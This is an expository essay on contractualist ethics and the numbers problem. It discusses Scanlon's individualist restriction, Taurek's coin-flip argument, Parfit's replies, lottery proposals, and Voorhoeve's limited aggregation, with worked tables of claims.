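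Adding more people who face the same loss does not change the test's result. Let Lᵢ(a) be the loss to person i if the rescuer takes option a. The strongest complaint against that option is C(a) = max Lᵢ(a), the largest loss that any one person bears, and the test selects the option with the smallest C(a). When n people face paraplegia, C is 40 for saving person 1 and 100 for saving the others, so the test selects saving person 1 however large n is.

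| People facing paraplegia | Their combined loss | Summing saves | The unmodified test saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | Person 1 | Person 1 |
| 3 | 120 | The three | Person 1 |
| 1,000 | 40,000 | The thousand | Person 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 40,000,000 | The million | Person 1 |

In the last row, a million people lose the use of their legs so that one person can live. The test produces this result because it ignores how many people bear each burden, which is also why it protects Jones. Many people who would rescue Jones will find this result unacceptable.

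The gap between the losses need not be large. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts from Parfit, either one person suffers agony for a hundred years, or a million people suffer it for one day less. The unmodified test favors sparing the one person because that person's complaint is greater by a day. A contractualist could answer that the two prospects are equally objectionable, since the strength of a complaint need not match the loss of well-being exactly. But a day of agony is just as terrible when it follows a hundred years of agony.

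Scanlon himself modifies this view. He suggests that the number of people affected can break ties between equal burdens, and may count when one burden is not much smaller than another. The test as stated so far provides no way to decide whether paraplegia is "not much smaller" a burden than death.

### Reasons and preferences

The points in these cases represent the strength of people's reasons, which can differ from the strength of their desires. Suppose person 1 is in a passing depression and doesn't mind whether they live or die. A vote would record no preference for being saved, and a measure of desire would put their loss near zero. Scanlon can say that the person still has strong reason to want to live, so their complaint stays at 100.

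Scanlon is a realist about reasons. He thinks there are facts about what people have reason to do and want that do not depend on anyone's attitudes. According to The New York Review of Books, he rejects the assumption that claims about morality or mathematics need support from a standard outside those subjects. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) expresses some regret about the name "contractualism", because it suggests that morality rests on an actual or imagined agreement. He thinks morality rests instead on facts about people's reasons to accept or reject principles.

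Constructivists in ethics hold that some moral or other normative truths are the results of a procedure. In *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, Sharon Street (2010) argues that this can be a theory about the nature of all normative truths, including truths about reasons. She distinguishes this theory, metaethical constructivism, from restricted constructivism, which uses a procedure to derive some normative judgments from others that are already correct. Scanlon's test is restricted in this sense because it derives judgments about what is wrong from correct judgments about what people have reason to object to. It does not explain what makes those initial judgments correct.

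Metaethical constructivism supplies such an account. Guardo's *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* quotes Street's definition, on which something is a reason for a person because the judgment that it is one withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgments about reasons. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a course handout on Street's work, gives the example of someone who judges that they have conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately. If flying is the only way to get there in time, they have a reason to board a plane, whether or not they realize it. When a person's judgments conflict, the more deeply held one prevails. Someone may want to eat a bowl of chili and also to live a long life, but not know that the chili contains peanuts, to which they are fatally allergic. If the judgment about living a long life is more deeply held, they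 have conclusive reason not to eat the chili.

On this account, the depressed person's complaint depends on their other judgments. The complaint remains strong if the depression has only hidden a deep commitment to living. But if the person has considered the matter fully and still sees no reason to live, they may have no complaint, and the rescuer should save the others.

Suikkanen thinks that anyone who builds reasons out of attitudes faces a dilemma. They could describe the procedure so that it can never produce, for example, the judgment that a torturer has no reason to stop, but then the description relies on facts about reasons that the procedure was supposed to produce. Or they could require only that people be well informed and consistent, in which case a torturer who met both conditions might have no reason to stop. Street accepts that reasons can vary with people's outlooks in this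 way. Suikkanen does not, and prefers to combine a non-constructivist view of reasons with a constructivist view of right and wrong.

Scanlon's test constructs wrongness from reasons, not from attitudes. If Street's account of reasons were adopted, the test would construct wrongness from attitudes in two stages. Each person's attitudes would determine that person's reasons, and a comparison of those reasons would determine what is wrong. But two parts of the test fit badly with Street's account. Generic reasons are supposed to belong to anyone in a given position, but on Street's account they could only be generalizations about what most people in that position care about. And while a person's outlook may settle how much their own legs matter to them, it does not settle whether their complaint is stronger than a dying stranger's. That comparison requires either a standard that does not come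 from attitudes or the outlook of whoever is carrying out the test.

None of this makes summing unavoidable, because how to combine complaints is a separate question from where they come from. A realist about reasons could add up complaints across people, and someone who thinks attitudes determine all reasons could still compare complaints one at a time.

### Does "reasonable" already contain the answer?

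Critics have long suspected that the test is circular. If people can reject a principle because it permits wrong acts, they must already know which acts are wrong, and they learn nothing new from the test. The word "reasonably" gives grounds for this suspicion. Adams (2001) points out that Scanlon deliberately chose it over "rationally", which he uses for a kind of consistency. Calling a rejection reasonable assumes that a certain range of reasons is relevant, and someone has to decide which reasons those are.

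Contractualists reply that "it is wrong" cannot be anyone's complaint, because wrongness is not something that happens to a person. Jones complains about the shocks, and a viewer complains about the missing minutes. We have to compare these complaints before we can judge that leaving Jones there would be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends this reply to unfairness. People who must keep off the grass because of their race object that the principle gives weight to their race, without needing to assume that it is unfair overall.

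This reply works well for Jones, since one can know that electric shocks are painful without a moral theory. It works less well when people complain of disrespect. Suppose that someone spends an evening and some money at the cinema, when the same time and money could have saved a life through a charity. They might object that a principle requiring them to give up every such evening fails to respect them as a person with projects of their own. The person who will die can also say that a principle permitting such evenings fails to respect them. Deciding which complaint is stronger requires a view about how much people may keep for themselves, which was the original moral question. The philosopher Thomas Nagel has suggested that, with the world as it is, there may be no principle of aid that both rich and poor would be unreasonable to reject.

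In *Morality and Responsibility*, Scanlon (2025) considers it a strength of his theory that it explains right and wrong in terms of sufficient reasons for rejecting principles. Its main problem, he says, concerns how much moral content the facts about those reasons already have, and he is "continuing to struggle with this problem". The individualist restriction is a further moral assumption. A neutral description of Jones's pain doesn't show that one should compare it with each viewer's disappointment separately, and a utilitarian could accept every complaint in the table and still add them up. The test can still be informative, though it isn't neutral, because it shows what follows in a given case once people accept that they owe each person a justification.

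Parfit found another way the theory could be empty. If "wrong" simply means "disallowed by a principle that no one could reasonably reject", then Scanlon's formula is true by definition, and people could accept it whatever their moral beliefs. Parfit recommends the more substantial claim that being disallowed in this way makes an act unjustifiable to others and blameworthy, and gives the agent reason for remorse. Scanlon has since written that he should not have presented contractualism as an account of what wrongness itself is, and that he can drop this claim without affecting the rest of the theory.

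### Parfit's case against the individualist restriction

Parfit (2003), in *Justifiability to each person*, argued that contractualists should keep the ideal of justifying principles to everyone but give up the individualist restriction. He returned to the argument in *On What Matters* (2011) and in a 2016 talk that used two medical cases. Jack and some other people are 25 and have conditions that will shorten their lives. The table shows the age to which each will live.

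| | No treatment | First treatment | Second treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case One: Jack | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Case One: each of the others | 70 | 70 | 75 |
| Case Two: Jack | 30 | 70 | 35 |
| Case Two: each of the others | 30 | 30 | 35 |

In Case One, the test favours giving Jack 40 more years over giving each of the others five. Parfit finds this fairly plausible even if there are twenty or more other people, but too extreme if the number is very large. In Case Two, the second treatment gives everyone five extra years. Jack would live 35 years less with this treatment than with the first, while none of the others would lose more than five years if Jack got the first. Comparing these losses one by one implies that the doctors must give Jack the first treatment even if a million other people die at 30 instead of 35, which Parfit calls "clearly false".

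Parfit infers that the size of Jack's benefit does not explain his strong claim in Case One. Jack has that claim because he would die at 30 while the others lived to 70. In Case Two everyone is equally badly off without treatment, so Jack has no special claim and the number of people who could benefit matters. Parfit thinks utilitarians go wrong by ignoring how benefits and burdens are distributed, not by counting people. He proposes that people should have stronger grounds for rejecting a principle the worse off they are, and that those with smaller claims should be able to speak for their group.

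Some contractualists accept the result in Case Two because they see the restriction as the point of the theory. They suspect that Parfit's reactions to his cases reflect an existing leaning towards consequentialism. Scanlon has also replied that the theory would demand much more of people without its restrictions, because small benefits to many people could together outweigh one person's objection to a large sacrifice. Parfit answers that a theory giving priority to the worse off would still be a clear alternative to utilitarianism.

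A contractualist could also measure complaints by how badly off people would end up, instead of by how much they would lose. Suikkanen states the test this way, comparing the most burdensome life under each set of principles. This changes nothing in the rescue cases, but in Case Two it gives the answer Parfit wants without summing anyone's interests, since a person who dies at 30 is worse off than anyone would be if all lived to 35. But the answer would be the same if there were only one other patient, and Jack would then have to give up 35 years so that one person could live five years longer. Parfit thinks it takes several other people, perhaps six or seven, to justify the second treatment, and a test can give that result only if it takes the number of people into account.

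Parfit's own proposal does not fully explain why Jones should be helped. If the viewers' complaints can be combined, giving extra weight to Jones because he is worse off helps only up to a point. With two million viewers, his suffering would have to count for more than four thousand times as much as theirs to outweigh their combined loss. Parfit agrees that leaving Jones to suffer would be unacceptable, so he needs something besides priority to rule it out. His description of Case Two suggests that this might be the size of each person's gain or loss. He stresses that each of the others in that case would gain a significant amount, five years of life, whereas each viewer would miss only fifteen minutes of football.

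## Saving one or saving five: equal claims and different numbers

When everyone faces the same loss, comparing complaints one at a time produces a tie. Suppose a rescuer has a small supply of a life-saving drug. One person, David, needs all of it to survive, while five others need only a fifth each. Whoever goes without will die, so the strongest complaint is 100 points either way, and would be the same with five million others. Most people still think the rescuer should save the five. The numbers problem is how to justify this judgment without adding claims together.

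The case comes from the philosopher John Taurek's 1977 article *Should the Numbers Count*, in which he argues that they should not. He thinks the rescuer may save the five but has no duty to, so on his view there is nothing to explain.

### Why Taurek would flip a coin

Taurek's main argument starts from what David could do for himself:

1. If the drug belonged to David, he could permissibly take it and let the five die.
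2. If David may do this, a stranger who has the drug may do it for him.
3. So the stranger has no duty to save the five.

Taurek makes a similar argument about friendship. Most people would allow a rescuer to save a friend instead of five strangers. Taurek thinks a duty to save the five could not give way to a mere personal preference. Someone who had signed a contract to save them, or a soldier with orders to do so, would not be excused by wanting to save a friend instead. Taurek concludes that an ordinary rescuer has no such duty.

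Taurek rejects the obvious reply that five deaths are worse than one. The outcome in which David dies is worse for David, and the outcome in which the other five die is worse for each of them. Neither is worse for the six as a group, because a group suffers nothing beyond what its members suffer. Taurek also argues that a person who prefers the worse of two outcomes is morally deficient. David would not be deficient for hoping to be the one saved, so Taurek concludes that the deaths of the five cannot be the worse outcome.

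If nothing favours either group, the rescuer can give everyone the same chance by flipping a coin. Muñoz (2024) points out in *Each Counts for One* that Taurek says only that he would flip a coin if equal concern for each person were his sole motive, though philosophers often read him as requiring it. Taurek also thinks the rescuer must save somebody, and may not save just one of the five when there is enough of the drug for all of them.

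### Parfit's reply

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, rejects the step from what David may do for himself to what a stranger may do for him. David may put his own life first because it is his own, but a stranger who gives him the drug is not saving their own life. Most people also think someone may keep their own arm rather than save a stranger's life. If a third party could always do for a person what that person may do for themselves, the third party could save one stranger's arm and let another stranger die, which is unacceptable.

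Friendship can be explained in the same way. Losing someone you love is terrible, and a rescuer who would suffer that loss may have an excuse that others lack. A person can also prefer the worse outcome without any moral defect if they would die in the better one, as David does when he hopes to be saved.

Taurek also said that he could not understand how to add up different people's pains. Parfit replies that fifty headaches in one person's life involve more suffering than one headache, although nobody feels all fifty at once. If a total can exist without anyone feeling it at a single moment, it can presumably exist without any single person feeling it. This seems right, but it shows only that five deaths involve a greater loss than one. A contractualist can agree and still deny that the greater loss settles what the rescuer owes to David.

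Taurek thought that a policy of saving the larger number would fail to show equal concern for each person. Parfit drew the opposite conclusion: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

### Does equality favour either side?

Muñoz tests both claims by treating the rescue as an election in which everyone votes for their own survival. Parfit's view works like majority rule, so the five win five to one. Taurek's view works like a unanimity rule, under which no group can outvote even one opponent. Under either rule, the result would be the same if David and one of the five swapped places. Social choice theorists call such rules anonymous, because it makes no difference who casts which vote. Muñoz concludes that both treat people as equals.

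Majority rule and unanimity differ in what happens when a vote is tied. Under majority rule, one person's change of mind breaks the tie, a property called positive responsiveness, while under unanimity it usually changes nothing. But a rule requiring a two-thirds majority also lacks this property, and it still gives every voter the same power. So equality alone does not require the rescuer to count people. Muñoz finds Taurek's view extreme, "bordering on incredible", but suspects that no argument from premises both sides accept will refute it.

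Nien-hê Hsieh, Alan Strudler and David Wasserman appeal instead to equality in the results. They argue that if there isn't enough of something for everyone, one should spread it as widely as possible, which means giving the drug to the five. Whether this is the more equal result depends on how one measures inequality. If one adds up the differences between every pair of people, the two results are equally unequal, because five pairs differ in either case. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality, is 5/6 if only David survives and 1/6 if the five do. By both measures, giving the drug to nobody would be perfectly equal. Spreading benefits widely may be a good principle, but it goes beyond the idea that everyone matters equally.

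Michael Otsuka has a different objection to those who refuse to count, which Cohen sets out in *Don't Count on Taurek*. A doctor has three pills for four patients whose arms and legs are all paralysed. For one patient, Susan, the first pill restores an arm, the second restores the other arm and the third restores a leg. Each of the other patients regains both arms with a single pill, and more pills would do nothing for them. If the doctor plans to give Susan all three, it would be better to give her third pill to another patient, who would regain two arms while Susan gave up only a leg. The same reasoning then applies to her second pill and to her first. But when Susan has no pills and everyone else has one, she stands to gain three limbs and nobody else would lose more than two. Comparing individuals, the doctor should then give all the pills back to Susan, and the same reasoning would again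 favour taking them away one by one.

Someone who counts people can stop at one pill each, since this restores six arms. Someone who compares only individuals could avoid the circle by measuring each patient's loss against the best they could get from any of the four distributions. But this rules out one pill each, because it is the only distribution that leaves anyone three limbs short of their best outcome. Kirsten Meyer replies to Otsuka that when patients start out equally badly off and each could gain something serious, none of them has a stronger claim, so the doctor should leave the choice to chance. Cohen finds this implausible because, if two people are about to die and one would suffer far more in dying, a rescuer who can save either should save the one who would suffer more. Meyer's reply is also incompatible with Scanlon's test, which depends on comparing the sizes of people's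 losses.

### Breaking a tie

Scanlon wants to justify saving the larger group without giving up the individualist restriction, which counts only the complaints of individuals. He borrows an argument from the philosopher Frances Kamm. Suppose at first that only David and Beth, who is one of the five, need the drug. Their claims are equal, so the rescuer may save either. Now suppose that Carl, another of the five, also needs the drug and can be saved along with Beth. If the rescuer may still choose David, Carl's presence has made no difference to what the rescuer must do. Carl can object that a principle permitting this gives his life no weight, although it is worth as much as anyone else's. To meet his objection, the rescuer must let his claim break the tie. The other three members of the group could make the same objection.

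Otsuka thinks this argument adds claims covertly. Henning (2023), in *Numbers without aggregation*, agrees, arguing that if the rescuer compares people one at a time, David ties with Beth and also with Carl, and nothing breaks either tie. Carl's claim can tip the balance only if Beth's claim still offsets David's, so it takes both of their claims to outweigh his.

Suikkanen defends the argument against this charge. On his reading, Beth's and David's claims neutralize each other, which leaves Carl's as the only claim the rescuer still has to answer. The rescuer sets out to save Carl, and Beth survives because she happens to be in his group. But David still needs the drug, and saying that Beth's claim cancels his treats claims like weights on a scale, which is what Otsuka said the argument does. Carl does have his own complaint if a rescuer ignores him, but that complaint alone doesn't show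 that the rescuer must save him.

Even if a rescuer must take account of Carl, she could instead do so by holding a lottery that gives his group a better chance because he is in it. Zhang (2024) raises this problem in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* and adds another. Saving one person instead of a billion seems much worse than saving one instead of two, but the tie-breaking argument gives each member of the larger group the same complaint in both cases. Scanlon later wrote that the part of his book on aggregation seemed to him the "least satisfactory".

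### Ranking the outcomes

Iwao Hirose argues for saving the larger group by comparing outcomes rather than claims. Kamm has a version of the same argument. It considers the rescuer's two actual options and an imaginary third in which Beth alone survives.

| Outcome | David | Beth | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| David alone survives | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Beth alone survives | 0 | 100 | 0 |
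| All five survive | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The first two outcomes are equally good because they differ only in who survives, which is the premise of impartiality. The third outcome is better than the second because it is better for four people and worse for nobody, which economists call the Pareto principle. Since the second is exactly as good as the first, the third must also be better than the first, and the argument reaches this conclusion without adding up lives.

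Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), a set of lecture notes, presents Kamm's version as an answer to people who think that nothing is better or worse except from someone's point of view. Muñoz thinks Taurek can resist it by denying that the first two outcomes are equally good and saying instead that they are "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are good in different ways. Things on a par are not interchangeable. The survival of all five is pure gain compared with Beth's survival alone, but it still involves losing David when compared with his survival. Philosophers who believe that one should save the five, including Kamm and Parfit, also deny that one life can simply stand in for another, so they cannot easily dismiss this reply as a trick.

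Taurek's critics could accept the argument and still have no justification for summing, because impartiality and the Pareto principle do little to settle choices between losses of different sizes. In the earlier choice between saving one person from death and three others from paraplegia, summing favors saving the three, while leximin, which gives priority to the worst-off person, favors saving the one. Both rules satisfy impartiality and the Pareto principle, and both favor saving the five in the drug case. Leximin favors the five because the worst-off person dies either way, so the choice depends on the next worst off, who lives only if the rescuer saves the five.

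Johan Gustafsson's *Utilitarianism without Moral Aggregation* (2021) extends the argument to every utilitarian ranking. Any such extension needs a further premise, since leximin satisfies the original two. It would be enough to assume that moving points from one person to another leaves an outcome equally good. Suppose the rescuer saves the three, so that person 1 has 0 points and the others have 100 each. If we move 40 points to person 1 from each of two of the others and 20 from the third, person 1 has 100 and the others have 60, 60 and 80. This is better, by the Pareto principle, than saving person 1, which leaves person 1 with 100 and the others with 60 each. So it is better to save the three, which matches the ranking by totals, 300 to 280. Although this argument doesn't add up points, anyone who objects to summing will reject the premise about moving them, because it already assumes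 that one person's gain can make up for another's equal loss.

The argument is also incomplete for a contractualist. Scanlon can accept that it is impersonally better if more people live, but under his test this fact does not give any individual a complaint.

### Letting the six decide

Henning thinks the rescuer's first duty is to respect the wishes of the people whose lives are at stake. His argument has four main steps:

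1. People with a great deal at stake in a decision have a claim to a say in it.
2. Unlike the drug, a say is something that everyone can have in equal measure, so the rescuer should give each person as much influence as impartiality allows.
3. Majority rule does this.
4. If all six people vote to save their own group, the five win by five votes to one.

Henning compares the rescuer to a surgeon, who may not operate on a patient without consent even when the operation would be best for them. For the third step he relies on a 1952 proof by the mathematician Kenneth May that, when there are two options, majority rule is the only method that always gives a result, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets a single change of mind break a tie.

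If the six voted to flip a coin, the rescuer would have to flip one, even if saving the five would be better. A rescuer who can't ask them should go by the best available guess about how they would vote. Henning imagines that a friend's house is on fire and he can save either her diary or her stamp collection. If he can't reach her but knows she would choose the stamps, he should save the stamps, although he believes she would be happier with the diary.

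Since five votes beat one, this looks like another way of adding claims. Henning answers that majority rule distributes influence equally and does not aim to satisfy as many people as possible. In his example, thirteen people choose among three options. Five prefer X, four prefer Y and four prefer Z. If each person votes for their favourite, X wins, even though the other eight like it least. He also argues that following the procedure is morally required and that the result has no separate moral status. A rescuer who refuses to listen to the six and saves the five anyway has wronged all six and, as far as this argument goes, has done no better than if they had saved David.

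Many people will find that last result hard to accept. Someone who saves five people without consulting them may have been high-handed, but saving only David without consulting anyone seems much worse. Muñoz identifies another gap, which is that a rule requiring unanimity also gives everyone equal influence, with less power to break ties but more power to create them. Henning considers tie-breaking the more plausible kind of influence but does not derive this from impartiality. His proposal also avoids adding people's claims only by counting their votes, which itself aggregates preferences.

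### What it costs to save each person

Zhang looks for a complaint that each of the five could make personally. He distinguishes the reasons for adopting a rule from what the rule requires. The individualist restriction applies to the reasons, so it allows a rule that takes the number of people into account if individuals have strong enough reasons of their own to want one.

To find such a reason, he considers what the rescuer gives up for each person. A rescuer who saves David lets five people die, and so treats David's life as important enough to justify letting them die. Beth's life is just as important, so it must also justify letting five people die. But saving Beth, along with the other four, means letting only one person die. There is therefore more reason to save her than to save David. If the rescuer saves David anyway, Beth can object that the rescuer has undervalued her life compared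 with his.

Carl and the others can each make the same objection. Zhang takes this to answer Elizabeth Anscombe's question about who in particular is wronged when a rescuer saves the smaller group. On his account, every member of the larger group is wronged. Each person's complaint also gets stronger as the group gets larger, because a rescuer who gives up a million lives to save David undervalues Beth even more than one who gives up five.

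Taurek would not accept that saving David involves a greater loss than saving Beth. Somebody dies either way, and he denies that five people's deaths are a greater loss than one person's. Zhang openly assumes the opposite. He thinks a total can give individuals personal reasons without itself being a reason, just as the value of the Grand Canyon gives a would-be visitor a personal complaint about losing it.

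The analogy helps, but the visitor would personally miss the canyon, whereas Beth would lose her life either way, and her own loss is no larger if four people die with her. Their deaths affect only how the rescuer, in choosing, compares her with David, so Zhang's argument depends on her having a strong reason to care about that comparison. People plausibly do have such a reason. Someone who learned that a hospital would spend twice as much to save a neighbour's life as to save their own would have grounds for complaint, even if the money would not have helped them.

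### Three ways to use chance

Some philosophers would leave the decision partly to chance. The table compares three chance procedures with saving the five outright.

| Procedure | David's chance of survival | Chance for each of the five | Average number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Lottery weighted by group size | 1/6 | 5/6 | 4.33 |
| Individualist lottery | 1/6 | 5/6 | 4.33 |
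| Save the five outright | 0 | 1 | 5 |

Taurek favours tossing a coin, though only as a way to express equal concern. Cohen lists Tyler Doggett as another defender of the view that equal chances are permissible. If complaints depend on people's chances beforehand, Scanlon's test seems to go further and require the coin toss. Suppose the five have a probability p of being the group that survives. David's expected loss is then 100p points, and each of the five has an expected loss of 100(1 − p). The larger of these losses is smallest when p is 1/2, the chance a fair coin gives. Suikkanen acknowledges this threat to contractualism, and he finds tossing a coin here so wrong that a theory requiring it would be absurd.

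Saunders (2009), in *A defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases*, defends weighting the lottery by appeal to fairness and answers objections from Scanlon and Hirose. Kamm has also defended a weighted lottery. One version, known as lottery voting, lets everyone vote and then draws one vote at random. If all six vote for their own group, the five again have a 5/6 chance.

Jens Timmermann's individualist lottery works like a wheel of fortune with one slot per person, so David and each of the five have a 1/6 chance of coming up. If David comes up, the rescuer saves him. If Beth comes up, the rescuer saves her and then has to save the other four as well, since this requires no further sacrifice. The lottery gives no group extra weight, but each of the five is saved if any one of them comes up.

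In this case the individualist lottery gives the same chances as weighting by group size. The two methods can differ when someone belongs to both groups. Suppose the rescuer can save either Ann and Bob, or Bob, Cleo and Dan. Weighting by size gives the second group a chance of 3/5. In the individualist lottery, if the wheel stops at Bob, the natural thing is to spin again, because he survives either way. That leaves Ann's slot for the first group and Cleo's and Dan's for the second, so the second group has a chance of 2/3.

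Parfit and Zhang both object to using chance when there is more reason to save one group. If a rescuer can save either one person's life or another person's arm, nobody thinks the rescuer should flip a coin, even though that would give the second person a chance. Parfit accepts that it is bad luck for David to be on his own, but a coin flip would not remove that bad luck and might pass it on to the five.

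Flipping a coin instead of saving the larger group saves fewer lives on average, but how many fewer depends on the numbers. With one person against five, the coin saves two fewer lives on average and gives one person a chance of rescue. With 1,000,000 against 1,000,001, it saves half a life fewer on average and gives a million people a chance. Lawlor, in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, thinks that numbers matter but that a coin may still be right when the groups are almost equal in size. This seems more reasonable than always requiring a lottery or never allowing one.

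### Not knowing which of the six you are

Someone who had an equal chance of being any of the six would want the rescuer to save the five. They would then have a 5/6 chance of survival, compared with 1/6 if the rescuer saved David, 1/2 if the rescuer flipped a coin, and 13/18 (about 72 per cent) if the rescuer used a weighted lottery. Their attitude to risk makes no difference, because the only possible results are life and death. Even the most cautious person would choose the option with the best chance of living.

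Rawls's parties refuse to assume equal chances, so they could not argue this way, but they could still reach the same answer using leximin.

The argument from equal chances is also a problem for anyone who wants numbers to count only when claims are equal. If the chooser maximizes expected points, the same reasoning favours curing 10,001 headaches over preventing one death, as it does for Harsanyi's chooser. Henning points out that asking what people would choose from behind a veil is a way of being impartial between them, which is different from respecting what they actually want. The rescuer can tell David that he would have agreed if he had not known his position, but David may reply that he does know it and did not agree.

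### Which answers keep to individual complaints

The coin and the individualist lottery are both consistent with the individualist restriction. Each gives David and every one of the five a chance of rescue that they can claim separately, so no one has to make a claim on behalf of a group. But both procedures can let five people die when the rescuer could have saved them, a result most contractualists hoped to avoid.

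Henning's vote and Zhang's argument are the best options for a contractualist who wants to save the five outright. Henning's vote keeps the restriction because anyone denied an equal vote has a complaint of their own, but it makes the duty to save the five depend on how people would vote. Zhang's argument keeps the restriction as a limit on who may complain and on whose behalf, but gives up the stricter idea that totals should play no part, since Beth's complaint against the rescuer depends on five deaths being a greater loss than one.

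If Otsuka is right that Carl's claim needs Beth's to support it, the tie-breaking argument violates the restriction. Hirose's argument and the argument from equal chances don't violate it, because they give reasons to think that saving the five is better, or that an impartial person would choose it, rather than appealing to complaints. A contractualist could accept these reasons alongside the test, but would then be admitting that the test alone does not explain what the rescuer owes to the people who need the drug.

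## Adding only the claims that are strong enough

Comparing complaints one at a time lets one death outweigh a million paraplegias, while summing lets 10,001 headaches outweigh one death. Many people want a rule that avoids both results. Scanlon points to one when he suggests that numbers may count if one burden is not much smaller than another. Under this position, which philosophers call limited aggregation, smaller harms can be added together only if they are serious enough to be "relevant" to the larger one. Otherwise, one should always prevent the larger harm.

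Voorhoeve turned it into a procedure, Aggregate Relevant Claims, which has five steps:

1. Give a claim to everyone whose well-being depends on the choice.
2. Treat two claims as competing if the chooser cannot satisfy both.
3. Measure each claim's strength. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help, and the worse off they would be without it.
4. Set aside any claim that is too weak relative to the strongest claim it competes with.
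5. Add up the remaining claims for each option and choose the option with the largest total.

Voorhoeve gives no figure for the fourth step. The running cases use a relevance threshold of one tenth, so a claim counts only if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest competing claim.

| Choice | Weaker claim | Needed to count | Totals after step 4 | Whom to save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 death or 2 paraplegias | 40 | 10 | 100 and 80 | The one |
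| 1 death or 3 paraplegias | 40 | 10 | 100 and 120 | The three |
| 1 death or 1,000 lost fingers | 5 | 10 | 100 and 0 | The one |
| 1 death or 10,001 headaches | 0.01 | 10 | 100 and 0 | The one |
| Jones's shocks or 2,000,000 viewers' match | 0.01 | 0.5 | 5 and 0 | Jones |

The procedure protects Jones without sacrificing a million people's legs. It also requires the rescuer to save five people rather than David, because equal claims are always relevant to one another. Van Gils therefore advises contractualists to look first for a solution to unequal claims, since it will cover equal claims too. But the fifth step adds up different people's claims, which the individualist restriction forbids. A contractualist who adopts the procedure must explain how the rescuer could justify the result to each person separately.

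Steuwer, in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, considers two ways to get the same results by changing the figures instead. The first is to count a death as infinitely bad. Then no number of headaches can outweigh it, but no number of paraplegias can either. The second is to let the value of preventing headaches level off as their number grows, so that it never reaches the value of saving a life. But if the value of preventing paraplegias levelled off too, then once enough had been prevented, preventing one more would be worth less than curing a headache.

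A threshold also has the awkward result that eleven people who each lose 10 points outweigh a death, while a million who each lose 9.99 points do not. *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices* (Mann 2022) describes Alec Walen's proposal to let a claim's weight shrink gradually to zero as the gap between it and the strongest competing claim grows. This removes the sudden drop, but some claims still count for nothing however many people have them.

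### What a person may keep for themselves

Voorhoeve's test, which counts only claims that one can sympathize with, is based on what people may refuse to give up for a stranger. Suppose someone facing paraplegia could use their own resources either to prevent it or to cure a stranger's fatal illness. Curing the stranger would be admirable, but most people think it is not a duty. Since this person may prevent their own paraplegia instead of saving the stranger's life, Voorhoeve counts a claim against paraplegia as relevant to a claim against death. Nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so a claim against a headache is not relevant to a claim against death.

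Parfit objected to Taurek that a third party is not always permitted to do for people what they may do for themselves. Voorhoeve can agree, because he uses people's permission to act for themselves only to decide which claims to count. A rescuer who can save either one person from paraplegia or another from death still saves the person who would die.

The rescuer can therefore tell each person with a headache that they could not have put their own relief ahead of this life, so they cannot complain that the rescuer didn't. When the others face paraplegia, everyone may press their own claim, and no choice will satisfy them all. Voorhoeve adds claims only in such cases. He presents the procedure as a compromise between two ways of treating people as equals, one that gives equally strong claims equal weight in a total and one that compares people's claims one by one.

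The philosopher Julius Schönherr, whom van Gils quotes, thinks the argument assumes what it should prove. If I may not put my headache ahead of your life, an impartial rescuer shouldn't either, but it doesn't follow that my headache should count for nothing. It could count in proportion to its size, for example by giving me a tiny chance in a lottery. Van Gils replies that the test only has to identify the irrelevant claims, and that a separate argument could explain why we should ignore them, perhaps one about having a simple rule that people can learn.

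That reply concedes a lot. A utilitarian also thinks that one headache matters less than a death, so the disagreement is only about whether many headaches together could matter more. Voorhoeve assumes that comparing people individually has some merit, and uses the permission to explain which departures from this approach are most serious. He says that he is not trying to prove that one should compare people this way. His argument can therefore appeal to people who are already drawn to both approaches, but it gives a committed utilitarian no reason to stop adding.

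Frances Kamm and the legal philosopher Victor Tadros explain relevance without appealing to what people may keep for themselves. Kamm holds that considering a trivial harm when someone's life is at stake disrespects that person. Tadros holds that the claim against death prevents the smaller claim from creating a duty. On views like these, relevance can be a basic moral relation between two claims. This avoids Schönherr's objection, but then we can locate the threshold only by intuition.

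Voorhoeve's test offers more guidance, though less than it might seem. If a person may refuse to give up a finger to save a stranger's life, a lost finger is relevant to a death and a threshold of one tenth is too high. Van Gils thinks people can reasonably disagree about such questions, such as whether blindness is relevant to death. That may be acceptable when a private person decides, but he argues that an institution needs a settled answer so that people know what to expect.

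### Death, paraplegia and lost fingers in a circle

Saving a finger matters less than a tenth as much as saving a life, but more than a tenth as much as preventing paraplegia. So when the rescuer compares three groups in pairs, the rankings form a circle.

| Choice | Claims that count | Whom to save |
|---|---|---|
| 3 paraplegias or 1 death | 120 against 100 | The three |
| 25 lost fingers or 3 paraplegias | 125 against 120 | The twenty-five |
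| 1 death or 25 lost fingers | 100 against 0 | The one |

Each group loses to one of the others. Alastair Norcross, a utilitarian critic of limited aggregation, objects that this violates transitivity, the principle that if B ranks above A and C ranks above B, then C ranks above A.

Norcross has a second objection, which Liao and Lim (2024) retell in *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*. If the rescuer can save any one of the three groups, Voorhoeve's procedure ignores the fingers, because a life is also at stake, and selects the three people facing paraplegia. If a boulder then blocks the route to the dying person while the rescuer is on the way to the three, the fingers count, and the rescuer must turn around and save the twenty-five. It seems strange that losing the option to save the dying person should make this difference, since the rescuer was never going to take it. A rescuer who wasn't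 sure whether that route was open would also have to find out before choosing whom to save.

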